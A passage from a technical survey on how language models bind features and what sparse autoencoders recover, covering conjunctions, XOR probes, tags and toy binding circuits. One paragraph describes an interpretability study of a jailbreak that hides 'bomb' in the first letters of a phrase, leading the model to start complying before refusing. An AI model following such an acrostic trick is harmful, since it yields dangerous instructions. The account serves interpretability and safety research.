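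Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models with public weights, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also often gave the wrong object. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and within each family the more capable models did better.

A score of 75 percent would not count as success, because a model can reach it without storing two pairings on one word. Suppose the model stores only the first pairing at each object, that Alice prepares food and Bob prepares drinks. It can answer both questions about preparing, and on average it will guess one of the two questions about consuming correctly.

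Two control conditions suggest that the shared word causes the difficulty. Most models were almost perfect when each statement had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name follows its verb and object, so the name's token can hold both.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways the successful models might pair each person with the right verb. They could use conjunctive encoding, with one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", both present at "food". They could use slots, with Alice and "prepares" in one slot and Bob and "consumes" in another. Or they could spread the pairings over neighbouring tokens, for instance storing one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

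A model could also avoid the problem by looking up the answer in two steps. The token "prepares" in the first sentence can hold Alice's name and the sentence's number, because both are available by then. To answer the question, the model could find that token, retrieve the sentence number and use it to find "food". No token would have to hold both pairings. Success on the test therefore doesn't show that a model has an explicit conjunction.

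The mechanism in the successful models is unknown. Outside researchers cannot examine the activations of Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and the models they can examine mostly fail the test. A model that reasons in writing can also avoid the difficulty by restating the sentence as separate statements.

### Functions that no sum can compute

Detecting a conflict is different from storing two traits, because the result depends on the combination. Suppose the only traits are brave and timid, and let $F(\text{current}, \text{previous})$ be 1 if the two characters' traits are opposites and 0 if they are the same. If $F$ were a term for the current trait plus a term for the previous one, then

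$$F(\text{brave},\text{timid}) + F(\text{timid},\text{brave}) = F(\text{brave},\text{brave}) + F(\text{timid},\text{timid})$$

because both sides would contain the same four terms. But the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. Applying a threshold to a sum doesn't help either. Both sums on the left would have to be above the threshold and both on the right below it, which is impossible if the two totals are equal. A model that detects conflicts must therefore combine the traits in a nonlinear step.

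An MLP layer can provide one. In its simplest form, it changes the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Let $x$ be 1 if the current character is brave and 0 if timid, and let $y$ be the same for the previous character. Two hidden units are enough to detect a conflict:

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$$

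The unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ is active only when a brave character follows a timid one, and the other unit is active only in the reverse case. Each hidden unit therefore represents a conjunction. But the output matrix can map both units' outputs to the same direction, so the layer writes only "conflict" to the residual stream. A later layer could then respond to the conflict even though the residual stream has no direction for "brave after timid".

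A layer can compute the same result from a different conjunction:

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

Here the last term is non-zero only when both characters are brave. The output is the same in all four cases, so we can't infer which conjunctions a model's hidden units represent just from knowing that it detects conflicts.

Bogdan and Lindsey used 20 traits and their opposites, 40 in total. Of the 1,600 ordered pairs, 40 are conflicts. A layer could detect all of them with 40 hidden units, one for each conflict, and still write a single "conflict" direction. Their experiment shows that changing the MLPs' input changes the answer, but it doesn't show which conflicts each hidden unit responds to.

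A layer may not need a separate hidden unit for each conjunction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a layer that takes many yes/no features in superposition and computes whether each pair is present together. If few features are active at once, the layer needs far fewer hidden units than there are pairs (499,500 for 1,000 features). It still writes the conjunctions to its output, as directions in superposition. The construction proves that a layer can do this, but doesn't show that trained language models do.

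A layer can compute a conjunction without writing it to the residual stream. A nonlinear function requires some interaction between its inputs inside the layer, but the layer may write only the result. Writing the conjunction itself is useful when later layers use it in several ways.

### Lookup tables for addition

Researchers at Anthropic traced steps of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a large sparse dictionary to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the residual stream, then worked out which latents influence which others on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two routes to the answer. One estimated the sum, as a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a latent for sums near 92. The other found the last digit. Its central latent was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, and it led to a latent for sums ending in 5. Together,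 the two routes gave 95.

The last digit needs an interaction for the same reason as the conflict. The sums 6 + 9 and 5 + 0 both end in 5, but swapping their second numbers gives 6 + 0 and 5 + 9, which don't. So we can't give each digit a score such that the two scores add up to 1 when the answer ends in 5 and to 0 when it doesn't. The researchers call latents like the one for 6 and 9 "lookup table" features, because the model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits. Storing these conjunctions takes little of a model's capacity, because there are only 100 ordered pairs of digits, and they are often useful, because the pairs come up constantly.

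The latent for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without explicit addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the combination influences the answer and that the model uses it well beyond arithmetic exercises.

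Another of their examples shows that a combination can have effects that its parts lack. Their prompt spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of an innocent phrase and asked how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply. Latents for bombs and for requests for instructions were active, but the latents for making a bomb became active only after the model had written a phrase about making one. Activating one of these latents earlier could make the model refuse immediately. Activating latents for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response and raised its probability to 6 percent at most. To get the immediate refusal, the researchers had to activate the latent at ten times its later strength, so the experiment doesn't show what a normal level of activity would do.

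A sparse dictionary may show more conjunctions than the model uses. Its training favours explanations with few active latents, and therefore favours composite latents. A model that computes last digits by a general formula might then look as if it had a lookup table. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes one such general method, in which the model represents numbers by waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies give the approximate size of the sum, and high frequencies give properties such as whether it is even.

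To see how waves can replace a table, place the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding digits then means adding angles. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is the same point as 180 degrees, the position of 5. A model can compute the horizontal coordinate of that point from those of the two digits:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

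A similar formula gives the vertical coordinate. The products are interactions between the two numbers, so the model still needs a nonlinear step. But the same formulas work for every pair of digits, and the result takes only two dimensions.

The two accounts may be compatible, since they concern different models and methods. The Fourier account attributes most high-frequency processing to attention layers, whereas the lookup latents describe the output of MLPs. It is also unclear how much of the combination the model writes to the residual stream. The lookup latent affects latents in later layers, so some information must reach them, but it could be only "ends in 5". Comparing 6 + 9 with 7 + 8 would help, because both equal 15. If later layers respond differently to the two cases, after accounting for the effects of the original digits, the model has written more than the result.

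### XOR directions with no obvious purpose

Models also seem to contain information about combinations they have no reason to compute. Samuel Marks began a debate about this with *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The XOR of two yes/no features is true when exactly one of them is true, so a conflict between brave and timid is an XOR. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that a model with linear directions for two features might also have one for their XOR, even if the model had no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was very unlikely and ran experiments to disprove it.

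Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Marks then trained a linear probe on the activations at the final full stop to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. A probe can reach 75 percent accuracy without any XOR direction by detecting whether at least one is present, which is wrong only in the one case out of four where both are. Marks's probe was almost perfectly accurate. Other pairs of unrelated features gave similar results, including some in which random text ended with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

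The interaction part helps explain this result. Let $r(a,b)$ be the average activation when the two features have the values $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. The difference used for the two coloured scenes is $D = r(1,1) + r(0,0) - r(1,0) - r(0,1)$. The interaction part is $D/4$ when the features have the same value and $-D/4$ when they differ, so $D$ is an XOR direction. Any interaction between two yes/no features produces such a direction, whatever causes it, and a probe can read it if it is large enough compared with the other variation in the activations. A model that writes a direction for "Alice and not" also makes the XOR readable, so the probe can't show which of the two the model computed.

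One explanation in the comments on Marks's post is that the interaction is a side effect of attention heads having a limited amount of attention to distribute. A head that helps write two features may write each one a little differently when the other is present. Another explanation is that the model computes many combinations early on because some may be useful later. Shah pointed out that combining other features with "not" could help a model handle negation, though that can't explain the combination of "true" and "banana". Marks leaned towards a third explanation, that the probe adds up weak signals from many useful features correlated with the combination.

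With the model's weights shuffled, the probe could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately but no longer beat 75 percent on their XOR, so the direction seems to depend on what the model has learned. This control matters because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, even networks with random weights make many functions of their input linearly readable. A commenter who tried small random networks found readable XORs only when the input repeated each feature many times, but such repetition is also common in transformers.

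Attempts to find the effect elsewhere had mixed results. One commenter tested a different model on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of a product review. The probes were more than 90 percent accurate on each feature but only 75 percent accurate on the XOR, no better than the baseline. Another commenter tested Pythia-70m and found accuracy above 75 percent only in the last layer at one point in training.

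If XOR directions were as strong as the directions for single features, they would cause serious trouble for probes. Suppose we train a probe to detect true statements, using only examples spoken by Bob. "True" and "exactly one of true and Alice" have the same value in every example, so the probe would rely on both. They have opposite values on statements by Alice, so the probe would do no better than chance there. Yet Marks found that a truth probe trained on one speaker's statements worked well on the other's. In the data with "Alice" and "not", each feature accounted for more of the variation in the activations than their XOR did. The XOR's relative weakness makes it less of a problem for probes and fits the idea that its direction is a side effect.

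XOR can also bind vectors of zeros and ones, just as the entry-by-entry product binds vectors of $+1$ and $-1$. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for such a scheme in language models. However, its usual versions rely on dense vectors, and the features in language models are sparse.

Marks's probes show that the XOR is linearly accessible, but not that the model uses it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover a feature from the activation, and linear representation, where the activation is a linear function of the features. An experimenter could test whether the model uses the XOR by reversing the activation along the XOR direction, while keeping "Alice" and "not" unchanged, and checking whether the model's output changes.

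## What each way of binding should leave in a learned dictionary

An SAE learns from one activation at a time, so its dictionary should depend on how the model writes pairings into a single vector. Wattenberg and Viégas predicted some of the resulting differences in 2024, though they call their arguments conjectural and often assume idealised data. Later theory lets us check several of these predictions by calculation.

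### The best dictionary depends on its size

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the dictionaries that minimise the usual SAE loss, assuming the best possible activation values, which a real encoder may not reach. When features are sparse and independent, a dictionary with one latent per feature is stable, meaning no small change lowers the loss. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found the same in a small experiment, where an SAE with four latents perfectly recovered four independent features.

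The result changes if latents are plentiful, because the SAE then has room for a composite latent for every activation that would otherwise need two latents. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, the optimum can have one latent for every activation in the data, or one for every group of activations that lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant offset. So no way of binding has a single correct dictionary. Unless stated otherwise, the predictions below are for dictionaries with enough latents for the parts but not for every combination.

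### Role matrices and echo features

Suppose a model represents one animal perched on another as

$$z = x + Ay$$

where $x$ holds the features of the animal on top, $y$ those of the animal underneath, and $A$ is a fixed matrix. Let there be $m$ possible features with directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, of which $x$ and $y$ each contain a few, chosen independently. If $A$ is random, it turns every $v_i$ into a new direction that is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. The activation $z$ is then a sparse sum of directions from the list

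$$v_1, \dots, v_m, \; Av_1, \dots, Av_m$$

and a capable SAE should find all $2m$ of them. It would have one latent for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A list of three animals would give three copies of each feature.

Echo features preserve the pairing, because which copy is active shows where the duck is. But the dictionary has twice as many entries, and nothing in it links the two copies. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one linear map that turns many latents into their duplicates. That might not work in every model, since the two slots Bogdan and Lindsey found were not simply rotated copies of each other.

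Grammar provides a concrete case. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" by taking the tensor product of each word's vector $f$ with a vector $r_j$ for its grammatical role, adding up the products and applying a linear map $W$. For any one role this is just a matrix multiplication:

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}(f r_j^\top) = A_j f$$

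So a tensor product with a few fixed roles is a set of role matrices, and it should produce echoes. With 77 occupations that can be subject or object, and five verbs, the dictionary needs $2 \times 77 + 5 = 159$ latents. Zhang and McCoy built SAEs of this kind from their fitted formula, with one latent for each word in each role. These SAEs explained 96 percent of the variance on average across six models. A dictionary of echoes can describe such sentences well, but this doesn't show that an SAE would learn one on its own.

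Echo features could also mislead attempts to control a model. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token. Later layers would then represent toxic content in the current token with the direction $v$ and toxic content in the previous token with $Av$. A probe trained only on harmless final words would find $Av$. Subtracting $Av$ everywhere would leave the current token's toxicity in place, and the best edit would probably subtract both directions in unequal amounts. Bogdan and Lindsey observed something similar in practice. A probe could read Alice's trait at Bob's tokens, but the model did not use it there for simple recall.

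### Order coded by relative strength

Echoes appear only if $A$ changes the vectors' directions. If it only shrinks them, a duck on a capybara might be $0.7\,v_{\text{duck}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{capybara}}$, and a capybara on a duck would have the weights swapped. The ideal dictionary for such a code has $m$ latents, and the same two are active in both scenes. Only their activation values show which animal is on top, so a list of active latents can't distinguish the scenes. *Order by Scale* reports evidence of this kind of code in a small attention-only transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs trained on a model of this kind, including one with a latent whose value tracks order.

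The sparsity penalty can damage this code. A latent that alone accounts for a component of length $\ell$ adds $(\ell - f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss when its activation value is $f$. The minimum is at $f = \ell - \lambda/2$, so a component shorter than $\lambda/2$ gets no activation. The animal with the shorter component would disappear first. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations also tend to drop it. If activation values also represent intensity, a low value on "red" could mean that the second object is red or that the first is faintly red.

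Intermediate cases are also possible. If $A$ turns each vector by 26 degrees, one latent halfway between the two copies captures 95 percent of the squared length of either, so a small dictionary is unlikely to learn a separate latent for each.

### Products and the growth in directions

A product code can have a separate direction for every pair. Wattenberg and Viégas write it as $r = \pi(xy^\top)$, where $\pi$ is a linear map that compresses the matrix of products into an ordinary activation. If $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j v_j$, then

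$$r = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

and there are up to $m^2$ directions instead of $m$.

The number of active directions also grows, which makes the parts harder to recover. If $x$ and $y$ each contain 10 features, a role-matrix code has 20 active directions and a product code has 100. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) states that finding which $K$ of $N$ features are active requires an activation with more than $K \log(N/K)$ dimensions, up to a constant. With 1,000 concepts, the formula gives about 92 dimensions for the role matrices ($K = 20$, $N = 2{,}000$) and about 920 for the products ($K = 100$, $N = 1{,}000{,}000$).

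An SAE can learn a direction only if that direction occurs often enough in its training data, so the SAE may also miss rare pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". Text about inspiring things and text about architecture may each be common enough to produce a latent, while the combination is too rare. They use the term "dark matter" for information that is present in the activations but that standard methods can't recover.

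Common pairs would fill the dictionary with narrow variants of one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas note that the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has one latent for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. This is weak evidence for products, because the sparsity penalty can produce such variants even when the code is purely additive.

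If the model uses products, the latents for pairs have a regular structure, so a researcher who recovered the vectors for the parts and the map $\pi$ could calculate the direction of a pair that the dictionary lacks. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left some word–role pairs out of the data for their tensor-product formula and found that the formula still approximated the model's vectors for examples with those pairs.

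### Tags

With binding identifiers, the activation at an attribute is $f(a) + b(k)$, a vector for the attribute plus a tag for pair number $k$. An ideal factored dictionary has one latent for each attribute and a few more for the tags.

Wattenberg and Viégas doubt that an SAE would find the tags. They point out that the only structure Feng and Steinhardt found among tags was distance, so tags could be practically random in each text, and dictionary learning would then have no recurring direction to find. Evidence from language models makes this unlikely, because tags transfer between kinds of text and follow the order of the list, so similar directions recur.

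The tags' generality also helps them avoid conflicts with latents for particular kinds of entity. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent is active only when some other latent is active, unless the two point in the same direction. For example, latents for "dog" and "labrador" cannot both appear in their natural form, because every labrador is a dog. A tag found only on countries would have the same problem if the dictionary had a general latent for countries, but a tag that also appears on foods and shapes would not.

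An SAE is still poorly suited to a continuous tag region, because its activations cannot be negative. Dorrell shows that for data that vary in only one direction, the best dictionary has at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions, and that it needs both when the variable takes its lowest value less than half the time. If a model encodes order along a single line, an SAE might therefore have one latent for early items and one for late items, with neither active in the middle of the list. Someone who found only the "early" latent could easily mistake it for a feature of opening sentences.

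In two dimensions there is no such limit on splitting. Suppose the tags lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE has $n$ evenly spaced latents. A tag midway between two of them needs a total activation of $1/\cos(180°/n)$, which is 2 with three latents, 1.41 with four, 1.08 with eight and 1.02 with sixteen. Each extra latent lowers the penalty a little, so the number of tag latents reflects the size of the dictionary, not the number of tags in the model. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional, meaning they don't break down into independent or mutually exclusive lower-dimensional features. If the tag region is one of these, it is natural to interpret the latents that cover it as a group.

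The SAE may also leave the tags in its reconstruction error. Dorrell finds that a feature can stably stay there if it varies widely while each latent is inactive. Tags vary this way, since they take the same values whether or not the attribute is Thailand, and absorbing one into the latent for Thailand brings little benefit. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports a related difficulty in a small transformer. SAEs did not recover its code for an entity and a relation as clean latents, even though that code is almost exactly a sum.

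### Fifty attributes and four tags

Which of these outcomes is most efficient depends on the number of latents and the length of the tag vectors. With 50 attributes and four tags, a factored dictionary needs 54 latents, and a dictionary with one latent for every combination needs 200. A dictionary that represents only the attributes needs 50, but leaves the tags in the reconstruction error.

Suppose each attribute vector has length 1 and each tag has length 0.5, measured from the average tag, which the SAE's constant offset can absorb. The tags are perpendicular to the attributes, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. By the earlier calculation, a latent that represents a component of length $\ell$ at its best activation leaves a loss of $\lambda \ell - \lambda^2/4$. A composite latent represents the attribute and the tag as one component of length $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.118$. If no latent represents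 the tag, it stays in the reconstruction error and adds its squared length, 0.25, to the loss.

| Dictionary | Latents | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes only | 50 | 0.348 |
| Attributes and tags separately | 54 | 0.145 |
| One latent per combination | 200 | 0.109 |

The composite dictionary has the lowest loss, but its improvement over the factored one is small for the number of latents it adds. Adding four tag latents lowers the loss by 0.203, or about 0.05 per latent. Going from 54 latents to 200 lowers it by another 0.036, or about 0.00024 per latent. In an SAE that also has to represent the rest of the language, those 146 latents would probably lower the loss more if they represented something else, unless the SAE was very large.

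A shorter tag, with a length of 0.04, is below the threshold of $\lambda/2 = 0.05$, so a separate tag latent would never be active and the factored dictionary would leave the tag in the error. Composites would still lower the loss, but only by about 1.5 percent, so training would barely favor representing the tag even if the model depended on it for every answer.

### Pairs that recur and pairs that are new

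A composite latent lowers the sparsity penalty each time its combination occurs. Its average effect per token is the reduction at one occurrence multiplied by the combination's frequency, so an SAE with limited space should learn composite latents for combinations that are frequent in its training data. But binding is most useful for new or rare combinations, as when a story puts Alice in Lima for the first time and the model has no stored fact to recall.

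There are a million possible pairs of 1,000 names and 1,000 cities, and the amount of data is an even tighter limit here than the size of the dictionary. Suppose the SAE's training text contains 100,000 sentences that each put a random person in a random city. Each name and each city then occurs about 100 times, but only about 95,000 of the million pairs occur at all, and fewer than 5,000 occur more than once. Real text is less even, so a few pairs would be very common and a larger share would never appear.

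A dictionary made of composites would also handle new pairs badly. Suppose the model's code is additive and the SAE has latents for "red triangle", "blue triangle" and "red square", but none for "blue square" or for the separate parts. In principle, it could reconstruct a blue square as

$$\text{blue triangle} + \text{red square} - \text{red triangle}$$

but this requires a negative activation value. Without one, the best it can do is activate "blue triangle" and "red square" at half strength. If the four parts are perpendicular and equally long, this captures only half of the squared length, and both active latents are false descriptions of the object. Separate latents for the colours and shapes would reconstruct it exactly.

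Even if the dictionary contains those latents, the encoder may not activate the right ones. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an SAE's simple encoder cannot always recover a sparse code that an optimal method would find. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that SAEs fail to generalise to new combinations, and compares a learned encoder with solving for the sparse code of each activation separately.

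A composite latent can therefore describe a stored conjunction, but a collection of such latents cannot be the general means of holding temporary ones. A model that has to learn a separate direction for each pair has the same limit, since it cannot learn a direction for a pair it has never encountered, but a model that forms products by a rule avoids it because the rule gives every new pair a direction. A latent for a common pair would then be accurate, but the dictionary would still lack latents for nearly all the other pairs. Finding a latent for "Alice in Paris" would not reveal which kind of model it came from.

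### Composites of an attribute and a tag

A good objection to this argument is that some combinations recur across texts. "Thailand, in the second pair", for example, occurs whenever Thailand comes second, whoever the people are. If an SAE trains on 10,000 country tokens, with 50 countries and four tags in equal proportions, each country occurs 200 times and each combination 50 times. Rarity will not stop the SAE from learning these composites, and the loss calculation showed that a large enough dictionary should prefer them. The same is true of the grid in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. Four people and five relations need nine latents for the rows and columns or 20 for the cells, and the cells recur from text to text.

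The objection refutes any claim that composites play no part in temporary binding. But a latent for "Thailand, in the second pair" doesn't include Bob. To work out where Bob lives, a researcher would have to find a latent for "Bob, in the second pair" active at another token and know that the two latents contain matching tags. The match may not be obvious from the latents' directions, because the tags on names and countries can be different vectors. With 50 names, 50 countries and four pairs, a factored dictionary has 108 latents, eight of them for tags. A composite dictionary has 400, each combining a name or country with a tag. Neither dictionary includes the comparison between tokens that completes the binding.

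In the longer lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, the attribute's token also carried information about the name paired with it. If the model adds Ann's name to the vector for ale, the ideal dictionary has one latent for ale and another for "belongs to Ann", which corresponds to the latent for Ann at her own name. Any pair, including a new one, then appears as two latents active together. A single latent for "Ann's ale" would again depend on that pair recurring.

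The table counts the latents for $m$ concepts, or for $n$ names, $c$ attributes and $t$ tags.

| How the model binds | Expected latents | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Role matrices | $m$ for each role | Nothing links the copies of a concept, and steering one copy leaves the others in place |
| Relative strength | $m$, with order in the activation values | Analyses that record only which latents are active lose the order, and the penalty removes weak parts |
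| Products | Up to $m^2$ for two roles | Common pairs become narrow variants, and rare pairs get no latent |
| Tags | $c$ for attributes and a small group for the tag region | The SAE splits the tag region, merges it with attributes (up to $c \times t$ latents) or leaves it in the error |
| Partner's name added at the attribute | $c$ for attributes and $n$ for partners | Frequent pairs merge into composites |
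| Separate directions for stored conjunctions | One for each combination the model has learned | A by-product of the sparsity penalty can look the same |

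## What sparse autoencoders recovered from bound representations

It is hard to judge how well an SAE has recovered a pairing without knowing how the model stores it. Researchers only partly know this for large language models, so the most precise tests use small models trained on artificial tasks.

### A binding circuit with a known answer

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes one such model, and *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one member of the team, gives the details. The model had two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLPs. Each prompt listed five to eight facts of the form "Alice lives-in Paris", each followed by a comma, and then gave a relation and an entity, as in "lives-in Alice". The model had to answer "Paris". The relation came before the entity in this final query so that the model could not answer just by continuing a sequence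 it had already seen. After training on 16 million samples, the model answered every test prompt correctly.

At each comma, one first-layer head writes an address (the fact's first entity and its relation), and the other writes a payload (the answer). Linear probes recovered the full address and the payload from the respective heads' outputs with 100 percent accuracy. The two second-layer heads compare the address in the question with the address at each comma and read the payload where they match. Both picked the right comma on every test prompt.

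The team tested whether each address has its own vector. They averaged the vectors for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation, then modeled each average as a constant plus one vector for the entity and one for the relation. These sums explained 99.8 percent of the variance, leaving only about 0.2 percent for any interaction between entity and relation.

Patching confirmed that the address controls the answer. When the team copied the matching address to the comma of a different fact, the model became uncertain between the two answers. When they also corrupted the address at the original comma, the model switched to the other fact's payload. Together, the two edits moved the original answer's score from about 24.5 above the other answer's to about 24.5 below it, on average.

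This address contains the entity's identity rather than the number of its pair, so it is more like the names that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found at attribute tokens than like a binding ID.

The team trained two SAEs with 1,024 latents each, one on the output of the address head and one on the residual stream after the first layer, where the address and the payload are added together. Both SAEs explained at least 99.7 percent of the variance, and the model kept full accuracy when run on reconstructed activations.

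The team looked for the latent that best identified each entity, relation, payload and address. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (how often the item is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the item is present). A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best latents' average score for each category.

| Place | What the latents should identify | Average best F1 |
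|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 0.585 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 |
| Residual stream | Full address (entity and relation) | 0.195 |

### Is a missing address latent a failure?

Because an address is additive, an SAE should have separate latents for entities and relations, not a single latent for "Alice, lives-in". *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* nevertheless treats the lack of clean latents for full addresses as something SAEs miss.

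A short calculation shows how little the score of 0.195 means. The model has 100 possible payloads and 1,000 addresses, which fits 100 entities and 10 relations. Suppose the dictionary is perfectly factored and all addresses are equally common. The latent for Alice is then active on all ten of her addresses. As a detector of "Alice, lives-in" it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so its score is

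$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

An ideal factored dictionary would therefore score about 0.18 on full addresses, almost the same as the SAE.

The comparison with linear probes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe can identify the full address every time even if no direction represents the entity-relation pair. The probe can add the evidence for the entity to the evidence for the relation, and the correct pair will have the highest total.

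The entity score is harder to explain away. A factored dictionary would score 1 for both entity and relation. A dictionary with one latent for every address would score about 0.18 for entity and 0.02 for relation, because each latent would cover a tenth of an entity's occurrences and a hundredth of a relation's. The measured scores, 0.585 for entity and 0.778 for relation, fall between these, so the SAE had only partly separated entity from relation.

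A latent scores 0.585 if it is active only for Alice but on just 41 percent of her occurrences. It gets the same score if it is active on all her occurrences but other entities account for 59 percent of its activity. The SAE might have split Alice across several latents according to the relation, or used the same latents for several entities. Reporting precision and recall separately would help distinguish these cases.

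The SAE's settings may partly explain the weak entity score. It was a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of examples, here an average of eight per example. An additive address needs only two active latents, one for the entity and one for the relation, but this type of SAE has no penalty on activity within its budget, so training doesn't favor using two latents over using all eight. The dictionary also had 1,024 latents, enough to give every address its own, while a factored description of the addresses needs only about 110. Retraining with two active latents and a smaller dictionary would show how much these settings contribute to the weak score.

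The number of combinations may also explain why the SAE recovered the payload so cleanly. There are 100,000 combinations of address and payload, far too many for each to have its own latent, so the SAE had to separate the payload from the address. Nothing comparable forced it to separate the entity from the relation. Yet the residual-stream SAE did not learn one latent per address either, since those latents would have scored close to 1. The SAEs in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* did mostly learn pairs, but there were only four to learn.

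The write-up connects its result to the "dark matter" that Wattenberg and Viégas warned about, but says it is not a full example. That caution is justified because the model could still do its task perfectly from the reconstructions, so the SAE had kept the information about the address and spread it over latents that are hard to label.

### Order in the size of an activation

The address circuit uses different directions for different parts of a fact, whereas the small transformer in *Order by Scale* encodes order in the relative size of two vectors. Attention can easily produce such a code because a head's output is a weighted average of vectors from its inputs. The weights add up to 1, so attending more to the first input makes its vector larger in the output and the second input's vector smaller.

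*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports what SAEs learned from a toy model of this kind that copies ordered pairs. In one SAE, a single latent's activation had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98 percent of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling the strongly correlated latent made the model swap 49.8 percent of all outputs, and 77.8 percent of the outputs where that latent was active.

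The two percentages also show how often the latent is active. Scaling a latent whose value is zero changes nothing, so all the swaps must have come from outputs where it was active. Those outputs therefore make up 49.8/77.8, or about 64 percent, of the total. A latent active this often is unlikely to stand for one particular token. It seems to represent order in general, which is surprising because the ideal dictionary for this code has latents only for tokens and encodes order in their relative values.

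One possible explanation is that each input's vector contains a part for its position. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the token parts, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the position parts, and $\alpha$ the attention to the first input. The weighted average is

$$\alpha(f_1+p_1)+(1-\alpha)(f_2+p_2) = \alpha f_1+(1-\alpha)f_2+p_2+\alpha(p_1-p_2)$$

The last term points in the same direction whatever the tokens are, and its length depends only on $\alpha$. A latent for that direction would behave like the one in the SAE. Comparing the SAE latent's decoder direction with $p_1-p_2$ would test this.

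These results come from one latent in a toy model, and nobody has yet shown that large language models use relative strength to record which attribute belongs to which entity.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Some latents in a real language model also seem to have meanings that depend on the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the very frequent ones come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, as Dorrell's analysis predicts for a quantity that varies along a line. When Sun and colleagues removed the space these latents span and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned far fewer such latents. They conclude that the latents reflect something in the activations and are not a by-product of training.

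In the middle layers, some of these pairs are active over long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. In one text, the two latents of a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, the same two seemed to track healthcare and a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's activations towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A second language model judged which topic the continuation was closer to. For several pairs, this steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic that the latent had been active on earlier in the same text. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when it compared the continuations with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent unclear when the examples came from other texts.

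A direction that means "the current topic, whatever it is" would be useful for binding in much the same way as a tag. Sun and colleagues caution that they have not shown a binding mechanism, and that the latents could represent some general property that is hard to put into words. They also tested topics, not pairings of entities with attributes. Still, researchers usually label a latent by collecting examples from many texts and looking for what they share, and that method would probably find nothing for latents like these.

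### Adding an adjective to a noun

The adjective test by Bolik and colleagues, in which "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", used 200 series of ordinary phrases. If $F(\text{shovel})$ is the set of latents active on the noun without an adjective, the lost-latent rate is

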